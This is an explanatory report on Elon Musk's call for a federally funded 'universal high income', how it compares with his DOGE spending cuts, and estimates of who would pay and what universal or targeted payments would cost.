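# Who would pay for Elon Musk's universal high income, and how it compares with his DOGE cuts

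## What are universal high income and DOGE?

Universal high income is Elon Musk's term for government payments to everyone that are large enough to live on comfortably. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, expects artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to make such payments possible by producing far more than people produce today. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a temporary White House body that sought to cut federal spending from January 2025 to July 4, 2026. Musk led it for a little over four months. In April 2026, less than a year after he left, he called on the federal government to send out checks.

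### The post of April 17, 2026

Musk called for universal high income on X, the social network he owns, shortly after midnight on a Friday. He wrote that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He dismissed the risk of inflation, arguing that machines would produce more than enough goods and services to match the extra money. He had pinned the post to the top of his account by the time Fox Business published *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

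Musk's proposal is two sentences long and lacks the detail a legislator would need to draft a bill. He did not say how large the checks would be, when they would start, or what would trigger them, such as a certain unemployment rate. The only source of money he mentioned was an increase in the money supply, which he brought up to dismiss concerns about inflation.

It is unclear who would be eligible. The stated purpose is to deal with unemployment, which could mean that only people who lose their jobs to AI would get a check. The Washington Times (2026), in an article written with the help of AI, described payments to Americans displaced by the technology. Fox Business wrote of payments to citizens, and the news site Semafor of an income for "everyone". If the checks were only for displaced workers, officials would have to decide whose job AI had taken, which is hard to establish when an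 employer cuts staff for several reasons. Paying everyone would avoid that test but cost much more. The word "universal" suggests that Musk means everyone, though he left open whether children or non-citizens would count.

### Basic income and high income

Musk's phrase "universal high income" is a play on universal basic income (UBI), a much older idea. A UBI is a regular cash payment from the state that gives everyone a minimum income, with no means test (a check on what the recipient earns or owns) or work requirement. Morris (2016), in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, described a small stipend that would cover basic housing and food "but little more".

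Unemployment insurance pays only people who can show that they had a job before. The economist Ioana Marinescu points out that this may exclude young people still looking for a first job, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). A UBI would cover them because it doesn't require past work.

In the plainest reading, universal high income is a universal basic income (UBI) large enough for people to live comfortably, not just subsist. But Musk does not always seem to mean cash. When he first used the phrase, in 2023, he said it would be a kind of "equalizer" because everyone would have access to the technology. Semafor similarly interprets it as robots and AI lowering costs until everyone can afford the good life.

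How large the checks must be depends on which of these he means. If machines make nearly everything cheap, a modest check buys a high standard of living, and "high" describes what the money can buy. If rents and medical bills stay roughly where they are, the check has to be large and somebody has to fund it. Musk moved toward the cash version in April 2026 when he specified federal checks, but his remark about inflation still relied on goods becoming very abundant.

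### What Musk has said since 2016

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long written in favor of UBI, wrote in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) that Musk's April post was "very much the same brief comment he made last time". The record mostly supports this, with one important exception.

In November 2016 Musk told CNBC that there was "a pretty good chance" of ending up with a UBI or something like it because of automation. At the World Government Summit in Dubai on February 13, 2017, he went further and called some kind of UBI "necessary". He presented this as a forecast, saying "These are not things I wish will happen", in remarks that the Basic Income Earth Network (2017) reproduced at length. He said automation would bring abundance and make almost everything very cheap. He thought the harder problem was how people without work would find meaning,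 and he did not treat paying for the income as a problem.

Musk introduced the idea of universal high income on November 2, 2023, in a conversation in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income". He predicted a point "where no job is needed", although anyone who wanted a job for personal satisfaction could have one.

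He repeated the idea in May 2024, speaking by webcam to the VivaTech conference in Paris. He said that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job", and that in this scenario there would be a universal high income and no shortage of goods or services (Fortune, 2024). In *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*, written for CNN, Kelly (2024) noted that Musk did not say what such an income could look like.

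At the Saudi-US Investment Forum in November 2025, Musk compared the jobs of the future to hobbies such as gardening. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, summarizes him as saying that everyone would receive a universal high income "from the state". The phrase "from the state" is hers, so it is weak evidence that Musk had already settled on the government as the payer. By then he was also predicting the end of money. Fortune (2026) quotes his guess that if AI and robotics keep improving for long enough, "money will stop being relevant", and traces the idea to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without scarcity.

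Musk posted his call for checks in April 2026. In June, Rogelberg reports, he repeated his claim that money would lose its relevance, because the output of goods and services would outgrow the supply of money. He was speaking with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in a conversation published the day before SpaceX's stock market debut made Musk the first trillionaire. The claim seems at odds with his call for checks two months earlier. Perhaps the checks are meant for the years when AI has taken many jobs but people still have to pay rent. That reading is charitable, and Musk did not give this explanation in either statement.

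Musk made his White House remarks to reporters outside the West Wing on September 29, 2026, beside President Donald Trump, after a lunch for technology leaders. *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fullest account. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term Trump had adopted as policy that day.) Musk said the most likely result was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income instead of a basic one, and that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he himself could get. A reporter objected that people without a job would get no such care. Musk answered that work would change as it had before ("Jobs have always changed"), and gave the example of the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand.

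The April post is the exception to Widerquist's complaint. In earlier statements, Musk predicted that some such income would arrive. In April he recommended a policy, specifying checks and the body that should issue them. In September, according to Stanciuc, he went back to predicting.

Musk's account of work had also changed. In 2024 he said that probably nobody would have a job. In September 2026 he said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear, as *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports. If that is right, there will be less unemployment for the checks to address, which weakens the reason he gave for them in April. He has promised abundance since Dubai but has still not given a figure.

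### DOGE

Despite its name, DOGE was never a department, because only Congress can create one. Trump set it up by executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The order renamed an existing White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service, and placed within it a temporary organization that was to end on July 4, 2026. It also required federal agencies to form DOGE teams. Musk was the public face of the effort and by most accounts its leader. Formally, he was a "special government employee", who can serve no more than 130 days in a year, and the White House told a court in February 2025 that he was a senior adviser to the president and not DOGE's administrator. He left at the end of May 2025, and DOGE continued without him. While he was there, Fortune (2025) reported that he would "check with the President" about a "DOGE Dividend", a refund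 of up to $5,000 per household if DOGE reached its goal of $2 trillion in savings. Spending cuts would have funded that refund, whereas the checks he proposed in April 2026 would be new spending.

### The federal budget and who controls it

Judging the size of the cuts and the checks requires comparing them with the federal budget. Revenue, called receipts in official documents, is what the government takes in during a year, mainly from income and payroll taxes. Spending, or outlays, is what it pays out. When spending exceeds revenue, the difference is the deficit, and the Treasury borrows to cover it. The debt is all past borrowing not yet repaid, so a smaller deficit slows the debt's growth but doesn't reduce it. The fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

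Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports the Treasury's totals for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, the latest full year available.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.24 trillion | $5.40 trillion |
| Spending | $7.01 trillion | $7.40 trillion |
| Deficit | $1.78 trillion | $1.99 trillion |

(Because of rounding, the deficits differ slightly from those calculated from the other rows.) In fiscal 2026 the government collected about 73 cents for every dollar it spent. Revenue set a record, even though the Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's tariffs and the Treasury had to refund $145 billion to those who paid them. Spending also set a record, and grew by more than twice as much as revenue.

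Total federal debt passed $40 trillion in the summer of 2026. That includes money the government owes to itself, chiefly to trust funds such as Social Security's. Economists usually look at debt held by the public, which is what the government owes to outside lenders. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts this debt at $32.3 trillion, or 100% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. It puts revenue at 16.7% of GDP and spending at 22.9%. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, made these estimates the day after the fiscal year ended, before the official figures were out.

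*After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, put the deficit at 6.2% of GDP, compared with an average of 3.8% over the past 50 years. Interest on the public debt alone cost $1.14 trillion. Reuters gives $1.36 trillion because the Treasury's gross total also counts interest credited to the government's own trust funds.

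Any new payment would start from a budget that is already about $2 trillion short, and that gap is expected to widen. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projected in February that, if tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are, the deficit will grow to $3.1 trillion by 2036 and debt held by the public will reach 120% of GDP. The office already expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt AI, but it does not project anything like the job losses Musk has described. In its forecast, unemployment peaks at 4.6% in 2026 and falls to 4.2% by 2032. That forecast reflects developments only up to early December 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the projections are a poor guide to an economy transformed by AI. They do show how much would have to change before abundance closed the existing gap, let alone paid for anything new.

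Neither Musk nor the president can order such payments alone, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only through appropriations that Congress makes by law. Congress passes these every year for much of the government, including most agencies' running costs, and if it misses the deadline, as it did in the fall of 2025, parts of the government shut down. For programs such as Social Security, a standing law sets who qualifies and how much they get, and payments continue each year without a new vote. A universal income would most naturally be set up this way.

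Congress's power over spending also limited DOGE. An agency can cancel a contract, but the money Congress set aside for it does not automatically go back to the Treasury. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to withhold funds permanently has to ask Congress to rescind them.

The federal government has sent out checks on a large scale before. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress passed a relief law that gave most adults $1,200, with smaller payments for people who earned more than $75,000 a year. The Treasury sent the money only after Congress had set the amount and the income limits.

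## What did the Washington Post report about who would pay?

In May 2026, about a month after Musk's post, the Washington Post published an article about technology leaders who want the government to send people money. AInauten's *Tech elites tout ‘universal high income.’ Just don’t ask them who’s paying*, an entry on an AI news aggregator, reproduces the Post's headline and summary. The summary names Musk and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and mentions critics who question whether billionaires would support "the massive redistribution" that such payments require. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, a post on a technology discussion site, quotes long passages of the article.

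Those passages do not mention DOGE, but Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* cites Musk's time at DOGE as one reason many Democrats distrust his interest in a basic income.

### The article's argument

The Post reports that technology leaders expect AI to cause an upheaval that may call for "massive infusions of cash to everyday Americans". It quotes Musk's April post, as well as Amodei, who wrote that eventually "our current economic setup will no longer make sense" and that society would have to discuss how to organize the economy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to champion a UBI and now prefers that the public own part of AI.

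The Post cites a 2019 study, co-written by the economist Jesse Rothstein, which found that paying every adult $12,000 a year would require nearly doubling federal tax revenue. Some of that money would probably have to come from the very rich. The main doubt the Post reports, raised by some experts, is whether technology billionaires, who "spent decades resisting regulation, unions and higher taxes", would now accept redistribution on this scale.

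Citing a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Post also reports that economists broadly prefer alternatives such as job retraining. It gives Meta as an example of a company that appears to agree. In late April, Meta announced free, rapid training for thousands of Americans to become fiber technicians on projects that include data centers. Meta would pay for the program, but it would prepare only a few thousand people for one trade that the AI industry needs.

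### Rothstein, Santens and Richards

Rothstein is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former chief economist of the US Department of Labor. He told the Post that the only way to fund a UBI is to "massively tax those enormously rich people who own the UBI machines". He added, "It's a nice surprise to hear Elon Musk advocating for that". Musk had advocated the checks but had said nothing about the tax. Rothstein was joking that anyone who wants the checks has to accept the tax.

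He presumably reasons that if machines do most of the work, the income that used to go to workers will go to the machines' owners, and a tax on wages will raise less and less. That argument is good if AI has replaced most labor. But "the only way" is too strong for the present, when most adults still earn and spend money that a government could tax. The Chicago paper itself describes a basic income that shoppers would fund through a sales tax.

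Scott Santens, who has campaigned for a UBI for years and runs a nonprofit, the Income to Support All Foundation, said of Musk's support to the Post, "I think it's a marketing tactic." He thinks Musk wants to build technology that could put many people out of work without making them angry, and that promising money helps.

There was certainly anger about AI to defuse. Le Monde's *Universal basic income, the utopian idea resurging in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes American students booing graduation speakers who praised AI that spring, and raises the question of whether technology executives share the motives of the philosophers and economists who championed the idea before them. But Musk has been predicting an income of this kind since 2016, well before the backlash, which counts against Santens's explanation. The explanation better fits his move in April 2026 from predicting an income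 to recommending federal checks. Whatever his motive, it doesn't affect whether the policy would work or what it would cost.

Jay Richards, a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects the premise that AI will end work. The Post quotes a commentary in which he accuses "the new AI prophets of doom" of "a failure of imagination" for assuming there will be no work in the future because they cannot picture it. If he is right, nobody needs to fund a universal income to replace lost wages. Musk came close to this view in September 2026, when he said jobs would change as they always had.

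### The Chicago Fed working paper

The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is relevant to both Richards's objection and the Post's claim about retraining. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others what AI would do to the US economy and how the government should respond. Ezra Karger works at the Chicago Fed and Otto Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. The Chicago Fed published the paper but says on the paper's page that the views are not the Fed's.

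The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer. Experts received $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, calls the 69 "leading economists". Some have strong publication records, but only two came from the group the researchers had set aside for well-known economists such as Nobel laureates.

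Respondents read descriptions of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They answered before most of the AI progress in 2026, so they might well give the rapid scenario a higher probability today.

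The economists expected some disruption but surprisingly little unemployment. Overall, they expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, about the current rate. In the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 3.5% a year and an unemployment rate of only 6% by 2050. The low unemployment rate seems to support Richards, but it counts only people who are looking for work. In the same scenario, the economists expected the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023, so the wealth that Rothstein wants to tax would become more concentrated.

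The researchers then described six policies and how each would be funded, and asked whether the government should adopt them. Three rely on a value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production and buyers mostly pay through higher prices.

| Policy | Source of the money | Economists for | Economists against | AI experts for | Public for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
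| Retraining support | 0.5% payroll tax, split between workers and employers | 71.8% | 19.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | Higher payroll tax on employers | 62.3% | 17.6% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 0.7% VAT | 55.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 15% VAT | 37.4% | 38.2% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Tax on AI computing, paid out as checks | Heavy AI users of electricity | 30.5% | 45.9% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
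| Guaranteed federal job | 0.5% VAT | 13.7% | 56.8% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

(The remaining respondents were unsure.)

The retraining policy would give people who leave jobs in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for up to two years of courses, plus help with moving costs. Workers still in those industries could spend up to half their hours on training, at 90% of their usual pay. The median economist thought this would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 and raise labor force participation by half a percentage point. Both estimates doubled in the rapid scenario. The gains are modest, and some economists warned that AI might advance faster than people could retrain.

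The basic income would give every adult citizen $1,000 a month on top of any other benefits. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth but to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, because some people would stop working once they no longer had to. A minority thought $1,000 was too little to change much. The economists gave the US a 0.4% chance of adopting such a policy by the end of 2026, compared with 10% for retraining.

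The Post was right that economists prefer retraining. But they did not reject the basic income; they were almost evenly split on it, with about a quarter unsure. They were also judging a specific package, a basic income funded by a 15% tax, and several objected to the tax as well as the payment. If businesses passed the whole tax on in their prices, $1,000 would buy only what about $870 buys today, so people living on the payment would be paying part of its cost themselves. Someone could oppose that package and still support a basic income funded by a tax on large fortunes, which the survey did not offer as a choice.

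The survey also didn't ask which policies people would want if AI did replace most workers. Respondents predicted the policies' effects in the rapid scenario, but they said whether they supported the policies without assuming any particular level of AI progress. Since the economists thought rapid progress unlikely, their answers are weak evidence about what they would favor in the future Musk describes. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable in that future.

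Of the policies in the survey, the computing tax comes closest to making AI companies pay for checks. It would charge organizations $50 per megawatt-hour once they used more than 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year for AI. Economists opposed it by a clear margin, many because they expected it to slow investment in AI or push data centers abroad. The AI experts leaned slightly in favor. Half of that small group works in policy, and its industry members are researchers and engineers rather than billionaires, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the owners of AI companies would agree to pay. They do suggest that not everyone who works on AI opposes such taxes.

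### Who had named a payer by May 2026

Some technology leaders had at least outlined an answer to the question of money by the time the Post's headline appeared, though the headline treats them as a group that avoids it.

Amodei had gone the furthest in calling for the rich to pay. In a January essay, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he argued on pragmatic grounds that billionaires should accept higher taxes on fortunes made from AI. He warned that if they refused to back a well-designed tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". The headline is unfair to him, because he was asking people like himself to pay. In an essay quoted in the Basic Income Earth Network's *Basic income is proposed by several AI leaders* (July 2026), he suggested funding a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets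 such as shares), if AI had permanently and substantially reduced the demand for workers.

OpenAI had also named sources of money in its policy proposals of April 2026, which included a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor, as Axios reports. OpenAI would presumably owe some of those taxes itself. The Post mentioned the April proposals in its article, which makes the headline harder to defend. On May 27, a few days after the article came out, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million, less than a dollar for each American, to help workers and communities through the disruption and to test ways of sharing the gains from AI.

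Altman's position was less clear. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He proposed collective ownership "in compute" (access to the computers that run AI) "or in equities or something else". Weeks objects that such private arrangements could leave people dependent on companies, and that real redistribution takes legislation and progressive taxes. Altman's proposal also leaves open who would pay, because someone would have to give up shares in AI or buy them for people.

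Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, had put forward a tax proposal in outline as well.

None of this shows that the industry would agree to pay, and the doubts the Post reported are better supported than its headline. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Semafor that she was skeptical of the billionaires' "willingness to pay or incur the taxes necessary", which she said would have to target AI. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave some support to her skepticism that same month, when he argued on CNBC that the bottom half of earners should pay no federal income tax and that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens. But Bezos was not calling for a universal income, and one person's tax bill is a poor measure of what a tax on all large fortunes would raise.

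The headline fits Musk best, because he was promising more than any other leader the Post discussed and had said the least about how to fund it. He had said that the federal government should issue the checks, but not who would bear the cost. The government can tax people, borrow from them or create new money, and each choice puts the burden on different people. Musk's only hint about funding was his remark about inflation.

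In October 2026, Gabriel Zucman, a Berkeley economist who studies the taxation of the very rich, said Musk should pay more in taxes and not just donate SpaceX shares. Americans "need billionaires to pay their fair share", he said in Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026).

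## How much would universal payments cost?

The gross cost of a universal payment is the number of people who get it times the amount each person gets. Musk has given neither number, so any estimate has to take both from other sources. Estimates usually start by counting every adult resident.

The US had 341.8 million residents on July 1, 2025, according to WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?*, which takes the figure from the Census Bureau. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) puts the number of people under 18 at 73.1 million a year earlier. Subtracting them leaves about 269 million adults. (The two counts are a year apart, but the number of children was falling by only 0.2% a year.)

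A common choice for a basic income is $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Particle.news' *Musk’s ‘Universal High Income’ Idea Draws Fresh Scrutiny Over Funding and Jobs* reports that Peter Diamandis, Musk's longtime ally, has used $3,000 a month as an example of a high income. That is the best available figure, and it comes to $36,000 a year.

| Payment per adult | Gross cost | Compared with federal spending | Compared with federal revenue | Compared with GDP |
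|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 44% | 60% | 10% |
| $36,000 | $9.7 trillion | 131% | 179% | 30% |

The spending and revenue figures are fiscal 2026 totals from Reuters. GDP is about $32 trillion, calculated from the percentages in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

Even the smaller payment would cost more than the $2.75 trillion that CBO expected the individual income tax to raise in 2026. The larger one would cost more than all current federal spending. To add it to the existing budget without extra borrowing, the government would have to raise its revenue from $5.4 trillion to about $15.1 trillion, or 47% of GDP, not counting state and local taxes.

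Including children raises the total. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. His figure implies about 308 million recipients. Paying all 342 million residents would cost $4.1 trillion a year.

Diamandis has also considered payments well above $3,000 a month. In Metatrends' *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)*, written in early 2026 with Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, he proposes a floor that would give a family of four with no earnings about what a household at the 30th to 40th percentile has now. If society chose to collect more of the gains from AI, the floor could rise to about 120% of median wages, or roughly $75,000 a year based on median full-time pay of a little over $60,000. Diamandis wrote the plan because Musk, when asked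 how a universal high income might work, had told him, "this is my intuition but I don't know how to do it".

### The Hoynes and Rothstein estimate

The Washington Post's claim about nearly doubling tax revenue comes from *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019), by Hilary Hoynes and Rothstein, both economists at Berkeley. They define a UBI as enough to live on without other income, and chose $12,000 a year per adult because it nearly reached the official 2017 poverty line of $12,752 for a working-age adult living alone. Two payments would put a married couple somewhat above the poverty line for their household, but a single parent with one payment would remain below theirs.

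They did the same multiplication as above with the 252.1 million adults of the time, which gives $3.025 trillion, or about 75% of what the federal government spent in 2017. Revenue that year was about $3.3 trillion. Without spending cuts or extra borrowing, the government would have needed about 91% more revenue, which explains the phrase "nearly doubling".

| | 2017 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
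| Adults | 252 million | 269 million |
| Cost of $12,000 each | $3.0 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Federal spending | $4.0 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| Federal revenue | $3.3 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| Extra revenue needed | 91% | 60% |

Today the same payment would require 60% more revenue, so the Post's figure is out of date if taken literally. But much of the change comes from inflation, which has raised tax receipts while the payment has stayed at $12,000. By 2024 the poverty line for one person was about $16,000. Paying every adult that much would cost $4.3 trillion and require 80% more revenue, which is not far from the original finding. The deficit has also grown, and covering both it and the $12,000 payments with taxes would require 97% more revenue.

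### Gross and net cost

Many people who receive a universal payment would also pay the new taxes that fund it. The net cost subtracts what they pay back.

A couple without children who earn $80,000 between them would receive two payments of $12,000, or $24,000 in all. A new 20% tax on all other income would raise the required $3.2 trillion if taxable income came to about $16 trillion, half of GDP. Under that tax, the couple would pay $16,000 and end up $8,000 better off. They would add $24,000 to the program's gross cost but only $8,000 to its net cost. A couple earning $120,000 would pay back exactly what they receive and add nothing to the net cost. A couple earning $200,000 would pay $40,000 and lose $16,000 overall, and couples like them would cover the gains of everyone below the break-even point.

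Widerquist argues that only the net cost matters, because a household that gets $24,000 and returns it in the same year gains nothing and costs others nothing. In *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), he estimated the net cost of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child at $539 billion a year, about a sixth of the gross cost. For $20,000 per adult and $10,000 per child, he estimated a gross cost of $5.692 trillion and a net cost of $1.816 trillion, less than 10% of GDP. He assumed that the government would take back 50 cents of each dollar of other income until a household had repaid its whole payment.

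In his reply to Musk, Widerquist cites a newer study he wrote with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar. They found that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would now cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. The poverty line rises with prices but not with the country's income, so economic growth makes it cheaper to lift everyone above it. He adds that 9% of GDP, about $2.9 trillion today, could fund "a pretty high UBI".

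Widerquist is right that gross cost exaggerates how much money would move from some people to others. Comparing $3.2 trillion with the defense budget, for example, is misleading because the Pentagon does not send most of its money back to the people who paid for it. But gross cost still matters because it determines how high tax rates must be. In the example, the couple's new tax takes 20 cents of every extra dollar they earn, even though they come out ahead. With Widerquist's 50% rate, a worker who also pays the 7.65% payroll tax and is in the 12% income tax bracket would keep only about 30 cents of an extra dollar.

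How much less people would work is uncertain. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that a $12,000 payment would by itself reduce hours worked by only 1.6% to 3.3%. Their estimate leaves out the taxes needed to fund the payment, and they expect high tax rates to discourage work further. Apart from some evidence on lottery winners, the estimate relies on studies of much smaller changes in income, so it is an unreliable guide to how much less people would work if they received $36,000 a year.

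### High payments and few wages

Net cost is a larger share of gross cost when the payment is higher, because more people become net recipients and each of them pays back a smaller share of what they get. In Widerquist's 2017 estimates, that share rises from about 16% at $12,000 per adult to 32% at $20,000. At $36,000 with the same 50% rate, a single adult would break even at an income of $72,000. The median adult had an income of about $40,000 in 2024, so most adults would gain, and a minority would have to cover a much larger bill.

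The gap would narrow further if AI took most jobs. Suppose the couple in the example lost their $80,000 in wages. They would receive two payments of $36,000 and, with no other income, pay nothing back, so the gross and net cost of their payments would both be $72,000. If most households were in that position, net cost would be close to the full $9.7 trillion, and nearly all of it would have to come from whoever received the income that used to go to workers. Widerquist's calculations start from the incomes Americans have now, when most working-age adults have jobs. They strongly support the claim that a poverty-level UBI is affordable in today's economy, but they are of little use for estimating the cost of the income Musk describes in the conditions he expects.

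Musk would presumably answer that the economy will be far larger by then. A payment that costs 30% of GDP today would cost 15% if GDP doubled and the payment and the population stayed the same. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected growth of 3.5% a year if AI progress was rapid, which would double GDP in about 20 years, or sooner if AI sped up growth more than they expected. But people tend to judge whether an income is high by what others have. If the payment had to keep up with average incomes, it would still cost 30% of GDP however rich the country became.

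### Paying only some people

Sending checks only to people who had lost their jobs to AI would at first cost far less than sending them to everyone. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked nearly 55,000 US job cuts to AI in 2025 and roughly 30,000 more in early 2026, according to Particle.news. Sending $36,000 to each of those workers would cost about $3 billion a year. That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out people who lost their jobs to AI but whose employers gave another reason, and young people whom companies never hired because of AI.

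The cost would rise with the number of people displaced.

| Who gets $36,000 a year | Number of people | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in the AI-linked job cuts above | 85,000 | $3 billion |
| Workers displaced by 2050 in the Chicago Fed survey's rapid scenario | 10 million | $360 billion |
| Half of today's labor force | 85 million | $3.1 trillion |
| All adults | 269 million | $9.7 trillion |

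Targeting displaced workers therefore saves the most when AI has displaced few of them. If AI took half of all jobs, even the targeted program would cost about as much as paying $12,000 to every adult now. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, has proposed a way to avoid deciding whose job AI took. He told Semafor that his "AI Dividend" would start paying Americans automatically once the economy hit certain triggers. The government would spend nothing on the payments if the job losses never came.

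Payments could also be limited by age or income. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated that limiting the $12,000 payment to adults under 65 would have cut its cost from $3.0 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and that limiting it to adults with below-median incomes would have halved the cost. With today's population, the under-65 version would cost about $2.5 trillion at $12,000 and $7.5 trillion at $36,000. Street Roots' *Guaranteed income can solve US poverty* (2021), an opinion piece, describes a plan that would bring every household above the poverty line by paying a guaranteed income to half of American families, at a cost of $876 billion a year, about 4% of national income.

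Supporters of targeting argue that money sent to people who don't need it can't go to those who do. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) makes this case and estimates that paying every adult $10,000 would cost $2.5 trillion a year. The argument is strongest when the budget is fixed. If the government has $876 billion to spend and can't raise taxes, it can either give every adult about $3,300 or give a poor minority enough to live on.

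If the government can raise taxes, the savings from targeting by income are partly a matter of accounting. The government could send the couple in the example $8,000 instead of sending them $24,000 and taxing them $16,000. They would have the same money and lose the same 20 cents of each extra dollar, but the program would look much smaller in the budget. Economists call sending only the difference a negative income tax. Diamandis's plan for universal high income uses one, so many people with good incomes would not get a check.

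The two versions differ more in who gets the money. People have to claim targeted benefits and prove that they qualify, and many don't. Hoynes and Rothstein report that only about half of eligible families took up the old federal cash welfare program, which ended in 1996, partly because of the stigma. At least 80% of those eligible claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a tax refund for low-paid workers. The EITC reaches further up the income scale, and recipients tend to see it as a reward for work.

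### Replacing existing benefits

A universal payment could also replace existing government benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein found that the main ones, including Social Security and the health programs Medicare (for older people) and Medicaid (for poor people), totaled $2.34 trillion a year. They write that eliminating all transfers would make "only a dent" in the cost of a UBI, but this seems inconsistent with their own figures, since $2.34 trillion is more than three-quarters of the $3.025 trillion cost. They argue more convincingly that cash is a poor substitute for most of these programs.

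Older people would lose the most. Social Security paid the average retiree $1,368 a month at the time, or about $16,400 a year, so replacing that with a $12,000 payment would have cut their pension by more than a quarter. Retirees would also lose their health coverage. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that the average senior's total benefits would fall by more than a third, even if seniors could buy insurance for about what it costs to cover them. Disabled people would also lose on average, because many of them depend on both cash benefits and public health insurance. The main winners would be working-age adults without children or disabilities, whose households received only about $500 per person in benefits, after adjusting for household size.

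If the government kept Social Security retirement benefits and the health programs, ending the rest would have freed $588 billion, about a fifth of the cost of a $12,000 UBI. Even that includes benefits for disabled people and for the families of workers who have died. Food stamps, cash welfare, the EITC and the child tax credit, the programs a UBI would most clearly make redundant, came to $194 billion, or 6% of the UBI's cost.

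Funding a UBI entirely from the $588 billion would have hurt many poor families. Divided among all adults, the money would have given each about $2,300 a year. A single parent with two children could get up to $5,616 from the EITC alone and would have lost that along with food stamps.

The political scientist Charles Murray has argued that a UBI could replace the existing system at roughly no extra cost. Hoynes and Rothstein's estimates did not support this. Murray's payment is smaller, at $10,000 from age 21, and half of it phases out as income rises above $25,000. He would also abolish many programs that they did not count, including federal student loans, public hospitals and farm price supports.

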